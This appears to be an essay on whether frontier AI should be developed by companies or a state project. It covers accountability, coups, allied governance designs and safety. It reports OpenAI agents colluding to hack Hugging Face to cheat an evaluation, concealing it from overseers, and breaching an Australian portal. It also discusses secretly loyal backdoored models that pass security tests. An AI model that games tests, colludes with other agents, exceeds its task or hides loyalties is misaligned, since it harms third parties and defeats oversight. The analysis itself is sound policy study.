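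Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as deliberate subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

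For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use Claude and contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. If Henderson is right about the effect of the September ruling, military suppliers' private values will matter less from now on. A company could still refuse to sell to the armed forces, but one that set conditions on its sales to them would risk a label that Anthropic says cost it billions of dollars in business.

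### Writing the limits into law

The government argues that elected officials should decide, and in Congress three Democratic senators have proposed limits much like Anthropic's. The summary in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* begins by urging the department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". The bill would ban mass surveillance at home, launching nuclear weapons with AI, and lethal autonomous weapons that act without human involvement. The reason for the last ban is that a human must remain accountable for each use of lethal force.

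Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, unveiled in June, would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, require the armed forces to record how they chose targets, and protect whistleblowers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is more permissive, since it would let a high-ranking defence official approve the most serious uses. Gizmodo reports that Schiff, Gillibrand and a third senator planned to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill, and a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

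If Congress enacted such limits, "any lawful use" would no longer include the uses that Anthropic refused, so the company could accept the Pentagon's clause without giving up its position. If Congress considered and rejected them, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the law had merely failed to keep up.

### Soldiers, spies and scientists

Intelligence agencies might also run a state project, and their mandate differs from that of the armed forces. They exist to learn what other people want to hide. Their officers deceive foreigners and break foreign laws as part of the job, and using AI for mass surveillance fits their work better than using it for autonomous weapons. American law restricts what US agencies may collect about Americans but gives foreigners abroad far less protection. There seem to be no good public surveys of intelligence officers' moral views.

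The civilian national laboratories come closest to private companies in what they value. Universities and contractors run nearly all 17 national laboratories, and most do open research in fields such as physics, energy and climate, though three mainly design and maintain nuclear weapons. Scientists at a laboratory like Berkeley or Argonne probably have more in common with a company's researchers than with infantry officers.

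But civilian and military agencies answer to the same president. After Trump's order in February, the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories told Anthropic to stop work, and within days civilian bodies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also stopped using Claude. The NSA, a military body, was using Mythos by April. Whether an agency was civilian or military predicted very little about how it treated Anthropic, and usefulness apparently mattered more, at least to the NSA.

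Chinese military and intelligence institutions differ more from American ones than the American ones differ from each other. The People's Liberation Army is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its members swear to obey the Party's leadership. Part of its purpose is to protect the Party's rule, so its mandate is worse for sharing power than that of an army that serves whoever wins an election. The Ministry of State Security combines foreign espionage with political policing at home, tasks that American law mostly separates. Civilian research institutes have Party committees too. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing's formula for military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable", leaves final authority with the state. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to publicly refuse the army a lawful use and then sue it.

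Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese articles on military AI in 2024 and found many experts who doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough for combat. That November, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would therefore be wrong to infer that Chinese officers are reckless, though their private beliefs are almost unknown because no independent researcher can survey them.

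### Where the yardstick finds a difference

The clearest difference is in whose interests the institutions are mandated to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to serve humanity, while armed forces and intelligence agencies serve a nation. The gap is narrower in practice, since Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over a surveillance limit that protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI to spy lawfully on foreigners. No military or intelligence body appears to have a policy on the interests of AI systems, whereas Anthropic at least treats the question as open.

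The evidence on sharing power is mixed. Armed forces in established democracies have obeyed civilians for generations, and no AI company has a comparable record of accepting outside control. But Anthropic gave up a valuable customer rather than help the state watch its own citizens, and the politicians in charge tried to ruin its business for refusing. The American record offers some reassurance to people who mainly fear a military coup, but very little to those who fear a president who commands obedient machines.

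There is almost no evidence on how open military and intelligence institutions are to moral change. Armies change in whichever direction politicians tell them to, and nobody has tested whether officers are more or less willing than AI researchers to revise their deepest moral views.

There is also little public evidence of how military and intelligence institutions view catastrophic risks from AI. Some company staff speak openly about the risk of extinction. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy does not discuss it, but a plan for equipping troops would be an unlikely place to do so. Officers may never have thought about the risk, or they may think about it a great deal in classified work.

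Most of the evidence against the state as a custodian of AI comes from one group of American politicians in one year. Trump was also president when the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020, which shows that the same president can oversee very different policies. His term ends in January 2029, so a delay of more than about two years would put any American military project under a different president, who might restore the old principles or move further from them than Hegseth did.

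## Which is easier to hold to account, a company or a state project?

Anyone who prefers a developer for its values is trusting whoever will run it when the decisive systems arrive. Google abandoned its ban on weapons work in under seven years, and the Pentagon's AI policy changed in kind between two terms of the same president. Checks, meaning the powers outsiders have to find out what a developer is doing and stop it, can outlast the people in charge. A good check restrains a bad successor as well as a trustworthy founder.

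A check also has to work early. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and take control of resources in space. Nobody could then force the project to hand power back, though it could choose to.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the faster the transition to AGI, the more depends on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions". He compares a fast transition to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. Slower progress gives courts and legislatures a better chance to act, which is a reason to favour a delay, as long as it slows state projects as well as companies.

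### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought ask whether the West should merge its frontier developers into a single project. Their best guess is that a merger would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power.

A merged project would have more resources than any of today's developers. Few people outside it would have the expertise to spot misconduct, and no rival would gain by exposing it. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have much weaker AI. It would also be closer to the US government, which has limited attention and would find it harder to keep some distance from one project on which everything depends than from five companies.

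Rules could soften this. The project could license many companies to adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government can reverse such rules, while a company that keeps its best product to itself loses customers to its rivals. They had also seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

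They are much less sure of the conclusion than of the mechanism. They call the overall question "very unclear" and say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone with a higher figure might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing or better security, if a merger provided them. They think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than whether there is one project or several.

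Opponents of nationalisation can easily apply this argument too broadly. Hadshar and Davidson treat merging projects and putting them under government control as separate questions, since a government can be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships while several developers compete. Either a single merged project or several competing ones could be under private or government control.

| | One project | Several projects |
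|---|---|---|
| Private | A company that buys up its rivals, perhaps with official help | American frontier AI today |
| State | A merger on the pattern of the Manhattan Project | Rival government laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed over nuclear weapons design since 1952 |

Two rival state laboratories would keep some of the mutual scrutiny that a merger destroys, although both would answer to the same president.

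A pause that exempted one military project could create a state monopoly even if nobody planned a merger. The companies would still exist, but their staff would gradually lose the up-to-date knowledge needed to judge what the military was doing.

### Coups without soldiers

Rulers need cooperation, and people sometimes refuse to give it. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted against martial law within hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

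Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. A leader whose machines can fight, police the streets and run the ministries doesn't have to persuade people to do it. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with systems that obey that person alone. An insider at a developer could train models to be secretly loyal to the insider, and the models could pass every security test, spread through the armed forces and later take the insider's side. Or a small group could keep the best systems for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design to itself and use them to gain power.

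A president doesn't control how private companies train their models, but already commands an army and has the legal authority to put AI into it. Nobody would need to hide that AI's loyalty to the president, because most people expect a military machine to obey the commander-in-chief, and a seizure of power could start with orders that looked lawful.

An AI company's chief executive controls training and learns about new capabilities before almost anyone else, but has no troops. To seize power by force, the company would have to get disloyal models into other people's weapons or build its own. It would also have to hide the plan from its own security staff, from rival companies that test its products, and from the intelligence services.

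Heads of state therefore seem better placed, at least until a company's AI could create military force before a government could notice. A state project would strengthen their position by putting one person in charge of both the army and the training of the models. If a private company developed the AI, a president and a chief executive could still conspire, but they would have to trust each other. The paper also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not affect all of those systems.

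### Elections, legislatures and courts

The simplest argument for state control is that voters elect the president but don't choose anyone at Anthropic. But elections are a slow check on decisions about AI. Presidential elections happen every four years and cover every other issue as well, and a second-term president cannot run again. Voters also have some control over companies, through the politicians who regulate them.

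Congress controls a state project's budget, since a government agency generally cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. It has no such power over a company, which can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors without its approval. But this power is of little use if legislators don't know what they are funding. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Presidents now have to keep the intelligence committees informed, but the law still lets them tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations.

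The government has legal duties that companies don't. The First Amendment restricts censorship by the state, so users could bring a constitutional challenge against a government chatbot that suppressed their political opinions, but not against a private one. Government agencies must also answer Freedom of Information Act requests, though they may withhold classified material.

However, somebody has to bring a case. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it had its own money, lawyers and legal rights. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* presents the dispute as an example of a government trying to crush a company that resists it. Under hard nationalisation, there would be no separate company to resist. The director of a national laboratory who objected to the same order could argue or resign, and the president would appoint someone else.

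Judges also tend to defer to claims of military secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court, without reading the report, let the Air Force withhold it. When the report became public decades later, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about secret equipment.

### Secrecy, the press and staff

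An employee who leaks a company's secrets risks being fired or sued, but one who leaks classified information risks prison. Frances Haugen copied thousands of internal Facebook documents in 2021, gave them to a regulator and a newspaper, and testified to the Senate. Prosecutors never charged her. Edward Snowden gave NSA files to journalists in 2013, was charged under the Espionage Act, and has lived in Russia ever since. The two cases are not exactly alike, because his files could have done more harm than hers, but the greater legal risk might still deter a researcher at a classified AI project from leaking.

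American newspapers can usually publish secrets from either a company or a state project. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop them from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But newspapers still need sources, and long prison terms for leaking classified information make sources harder to find. This difference between state projects and companies is shrinking, because AI companies now do classified work too, and their staff have complained that they cannot see how the armed forces use the models.

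Researchers who distrust a company can also leave to join or start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did, and losing them hurts the company. If the state had a monopoly, researchers who left its project would have to give up frontier work.

But staff don't always use their power to make leaders more accountable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which forced the board to bring him back within five days.

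Automated research would weaken the staff's power in both companies and state projects, because a mass resignation would hardly slow the work. The AI systems themselves might still refuse unlawful orders, but that would depend on their training, so the check would pass from hundreds of employees to the few people who control training.

### Rivals and shareholders

Companies test each other's models, hire each other's staff and publicise each other's failures, and customers can switch between them. These checks don't help much when the objectionable behaviour is profitable, since a company that refuses a contract may lose it to a competitor. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other companies signed.

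Shareholders are a weak check on danger to the public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes. At public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue to enforce the public purpose. Most shareholders want a return on their money, so they are more likely to punish waste or lies to investors than risks to other people's lives. Listed companies do have to publish their finances and main risks, and investors can sue them for misleading the market, whereas a classified project publishes nothing comparable.

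### The case for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Anthropic's successful stock market listing in November 2026 made that less likely. After nationalising them, Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and the data centres would run like public electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

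The main reasons given for the split are economic, but it could also make the project more accountable. A laboratory without its own computers cannot secretly train a huge model unless the people who run the data centres cooperate, and some of those people would work for a city or a state instead of the president.

Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. None of these works at the frontier or has anything a dictator would want, so they show that public laboratories can make useful models, but not that a government can use very powerful ones with restraint. One reader of Schneier's blog replied that the present administration would use nationalised companies for authoritarian control. The proposal depends on Congress being willing to stand up to the president.

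The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for them to fail. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. It begins with a bill Anthropic has drafted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission to harm 50 people. That is unfair, because a limit on one emergency power does not make lesser harms legal. But a company drafting the law meant to restrain it is a good example of what worries him.

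Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing, because this is "a sovereignty question, and the people must win". The argument applies even to a well-run company with good values, because citizens no longer govern themselves if a private group has enough power to rival the state.

His method is harder to defend. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece in his newsletter, Forever Wars, proposes using the Defense Production Act to get as close to confiscation as possible. It acknowledges two obstacles: the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and the fact that Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. It suggests restoring that power and persuading the Court to discard the steel ruling, by adding justices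 if necessary. It also counts on judges' reluctance to interfere in national-security cases. But a president who took over the companies this way would then run them with weaker courts and fewer legal limits, and so would the next president.

### The case against

Adam Thierer made the opposite case for the R Street Institute in June 2026. He expects companies with government owners to spend their effort pleasing politicians. He cites OECD reports on state-owned enterprises, which found political interference, unclear responsibility and patronage. He also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with a similar stake in an AI company could influence its models' output. Thierer prefers general regulation and broad taxes.

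Part of Thierer's evidence also counts against private ownership. He describes how Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. Carr could put pressure on these private companies without the government owning shares in them. Thierer also relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who found that regulators came to identify the public interest with the interests of the companies they regulated. Kahn was writing about private utilities, and later worked with the Carter administration and Congress to dismantle the agency that had protected private airlines from competition.

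These examples suggest that the danger comes from a close relationship between officials and a few protected firms, whoever owns the shares. The soft nationalisation of 2026 already shows some of this closeness. Officials approved customers for GPT-5.6 under unpublished rules, and a company that depends on such approval has good reason to keep officials happy.

### An allied partnership

The United States could lead a partnership in which allies contributed money, chips and researchers in return for a say. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a discouraging precedent. Under it, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, largely as a formality. The next year Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain.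 In 1948 Britain gave up its veto.

Allies would have more to bargain with over AI. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. These allies could stop a bad decision by withholding supplies, but that would work slowly and wouldn't affect a project that already had all the chips it needed.

### Forethought's international project

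William MacAskill's note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes a design meant to give allies stronger powers. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built a global network of communications satellites and is described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other countries gradually gained influence.

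The AI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more private companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

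Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block any decision. A major decision, such as releasing a model or changing the values its developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

The full treaty text in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the second requirement. This matters because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent on sale and only voting shares counted, the American 52 per cent would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78 per cent. The United States could then make every major decision, including amending the treaty, without any ally's support. MacAskill warns that many of the details are probably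 wrong, and a redraft could easily fix this one.

The physical checks don't depend on counting votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Britain had no such checks in 1946. Even so, a government that controlled half the data centres might find a way to disable the switches on its own soil, and MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them.

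MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than one democracy because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of nine leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to be one, the chance that at least five did would be only about one in 1,100. But the chances are not independent, because political movements spread across borders, and in this design the American leader would decide most matters alone. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

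### Bostrom's shared ownership

Bostrom would keep AI developers privately owned and spread their ownership across the world. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it.

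The company and the government could each stop some of the other's bad decisions. Officials could block a dangerous product, and the company could refuse to build something that officials wanted. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys to American data centres. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed signals from at least four to keep running, shutting them down would take six countries withholding their signals. The keys are meant to protect investors from an American seizure, but the countries could perhaps use them against other abuses too.

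Bostrom argues that shared ownership would also be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He gets about 0.96 for a state project in which all Americans have an equal say, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures are close to complete inequality, and neither measures whether anyone could stop a decision.

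The voting rules could undo much of the benefit. In Bostrom's example, each ordinary share has one vote, and each share in a special class, which could go to founders, has 1,000. If the special shares made up 1 per cent of the total, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and wants voting power to be widely spread, but founders have usually wanted it concentrated.

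Bostrom wants political and business elites to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. But the same people would lose money if a regulator halted a profitable but dangerous model, so their ownership might weaken the government's check on the company while strengthening the company's check on the government.

### When a state project would be more accountable

Today's companies set a low standard. One or two people control some of them, and most of their safety commitments are voluntary. A state project could do better, but it would need most of the following:

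- **A competent rival.** This could be a second national laboratory or private companies with models close to the frontier. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to basic training and safety tests, and making it share slightly weaker models with companies that would develop and sell them.
- **Overseers whom the president cannot dismiss.** A congressional committee with its own technical staff and full security clearance could approve money for one large training run at a time.
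- **A safe way to report abuses.** Staff would need legal protection when they took classified evidence to Congress, and somebody outside the project would need the right to sue.
- **Models that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the president.** Independent testers would have to check them for secret loyalties.

A civilian laboratory that met these conditions would probably be easier to hold to account than a company controlled by one founder, and perhaps easier than Anthropic, whose unusual trust has never had to overrule the company's leaders in a crisis. A classified military project would meet almost none of these conditions without special legislation.

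A national pause with a military exemption would make the conditions harder to meet, because it would hold back the competent rivals and move the work behind security clearances. A delay that also bound the armed forces would give Congress time to set up the overseers and protect the staff before the leaders of any project, public or private, were powerful enough to ignore them. If officials instead took over the companies in an emergency, they would probably put off those safeguards until the project's leaders might no longer have to accept them.

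## Would a state project take more care over safety?

A project can be properly accountable and still lose control of the system it builds. Bostrom suspects that military developers would "perhaps" be less competent at preventing this, but he gives no evidence. Nobody can test the idea directly, because no government has built a frontier model. The indirect evidence comes from the pressures each kind of developer would face, and from how AI companies and nuclear agencies have handled accidents.

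### What a government could do more easily

Supporters of a takeover point out that a state project, unlike a company, would have no product to launch. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, says companies are competing for a large share of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year. A state project could also keep its data centres off the internet, which a company with online customers can't do.

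Merging the American developers would also leave fewer projects that could cause a disaster, but how much this reduces the risk depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 4 per cent chance of losing control of a very powerful system. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is about 18 per cent. A single state project with an 8 per cent chance would then be safer overall, despite being twice as risky as any one company. But the companies use similar methods, so their risks may not be independent. If one hidden flaw would defeat either all of them or none, their combined risk is only 4 per cent, half that of the state project.

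Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought expect that merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow separate companies, and teams inside a single project might compete with each other. Competition can also help safety, because companies publish alignment research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The strongest advantage is probably the power to stop. Companies have published thresholds at which they would pause, but fear of less careful rivals weakens such promises, as it did at Anthropic. A single government project could set one list of thresholds without that worry, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes seven features for one:

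- **Reporting.** Technical staff report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appears. Urgent warnings go straight to the top, as in an American intelligence system that cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
- **Pauses.** Any technical worker can halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.
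- **A board.** Civilian technical experts have legal power to forbid the training or internal use of a model.
- **Auditors.** One team checks whether the project follows its rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- **Intelligence on rivals.** A separate office tracks foreign progress, so that the people building the system can't exaggerate the threat to justify haste.
- **Verification.** A national laboratory works on ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty.
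- **Limits on automated research.** If AI makes research 30 times faster, people may need to do 30 times as much reviewing, so the project caps the speed-up.

The board would vote before a training run, after its first stage, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received wider permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. Similarly, American nuclear regulators require evidence that a reactor design would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

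Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for AI far more capable than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following these rules would in effect delay AGI. So a state project this careful is unlikely to be fast. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board that can impose requirements, but the Pentagon's current leaders have chosen speed, and their AI strategy set up a board to waive requirements.

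### Protection against theft

Theft is a safety problem because the thief gets a powerful model without the people who know its faults. It also shortens the leading developer's advantage, which leaves less time for careful work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models.

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But Hadshar and Davidson think China would also try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from it. If the project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, its extra staff and buildings would give spies more ways in. The two researchers therefore expect a merger to do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China. They also think the government could in principle protect several companies,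 by providing security itself or by requiring it.

### Who would do the alignment work?

A government can commandeer chips much more easily than it can replace alignment researchers, who work mostly at a few companies. Some would refuse to work for the military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that strict surveillance might deter others. Security clearances would be another obstacle, because a large fraction of the top AI researchers are Chinese nationals (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

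These losses would probably hurt alignment work more than the rest of the project. People who study how AI might escape control tend to worry about it, and the most worried are the most likely to refuse to join a project meant to win a race. Few other AI researchers share their concern. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. But people also joined the Manhattan Project out of fear, and some alignment researchers would join a state project because they feared what it would do without them.

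Secrecy would deprive the project of outside criticism. Its staff could read published research from universities and companies, but outsiders couldn't examine its models or point out that a method had failed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing independent experts from groups such as METR and Redwood Research to the board, which would partly make up for this. A few cleared experts are a poor substitute for thousands of outsiders trying to break a model, though they would see far more than the outsiders do.

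### The race with China

People who want an American state project often argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind this argument and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country that has it a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. The advantage would have to be great enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
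2. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could try to steal the technology or to stop the project.
3. If theft works, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. If security is too good for theft, China has more reason to attack, and a project concentrated in a few secure places is easier to hit.
4. The United States could escape this dilemma if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could hide the project, but a project that size is very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for caution.
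5. Only very fast progress could produce such an advantage, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

A government might still race because it feared being second. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who think their own project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but that if they wait, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will go ahead with the project.

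Katzke and Futerman reply that each country would rather stop, provided the other does too. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two numbers, but their text describes this game.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country's average payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. The threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose, so it proves little about real governments, but it explains why they care so much about verification. Inspectors could change what both sides do by making each slightly more confident that the other will hold back.

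Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and then secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it might openly attack computer systems, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

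Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could hold back reckless projects and so postpone superintelligence. But it could also reduce the safety of a project that went ahead. If a model behaved oddly, its developers might not know whether they had made a mistake or a foreign agency had tampered with the training.

They also fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, who reportedly would not accept more than a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times higher. They place Compton's decision after Germany's defeat, but his memoir dates it to 1942, when American scientists still feared a German bomb. If the memoir is right, a state project did set itself a strict limit during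 a race. However, Compton's colleagues could calculate the physics, and nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI.

Other researchers doubt that rivals would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. President Trump's speech to the United Nations suggests that at least one leader no longer dismisses superintelligence.

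Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race has begun. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. An American state project meant to win the race might therefore start it. China could also feel threatened by a private American company, but a company can plausibly say it is building a product. If the government announced a new Manhattan Project, its strategic purpose would be clear to China.

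Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the American AI developers would intensify the race with China, though they are unsure. Combining all the American chips could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might combine its own developers in response, and a US government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

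### What OpenAI's agents did

The best evidence of how a company handles a serious AI failure comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when some of them broke into the platform Hugging Face to try to get a good result on the test. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that attacking a real company was not part of their task. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

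OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

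OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August and let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it missed the first signs of the behaviour. METR has since asked for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

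OpenAI was slower to report another case. One of its agents breached an Australian government health-insurance portal in June, and the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times, but no court has ruled on that yet. California would have found it much harder to sue a federal project, because a plaintiff can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it.

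This is a poor record, but it isn't clear that a government would have done better. Nobody has shown that commercial haste caused the break-in, and a military project would have at least as much reason to train and test AI for hacking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that better security controls alone won't solve the problem. A state project could disconnect its computers from the internet, which would help. Governments are also good at providing guards and background checks, but these are designed to stop people rather than AI agents.

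### Nuclear bombs and naval reactors

Governments have a much longer record with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents involving American weapons between 1950 and 1980. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a government study that counted at least 1,200 weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and early 1968, though many were minor. No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident, but some came close. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

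False alarms were also dangerous. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

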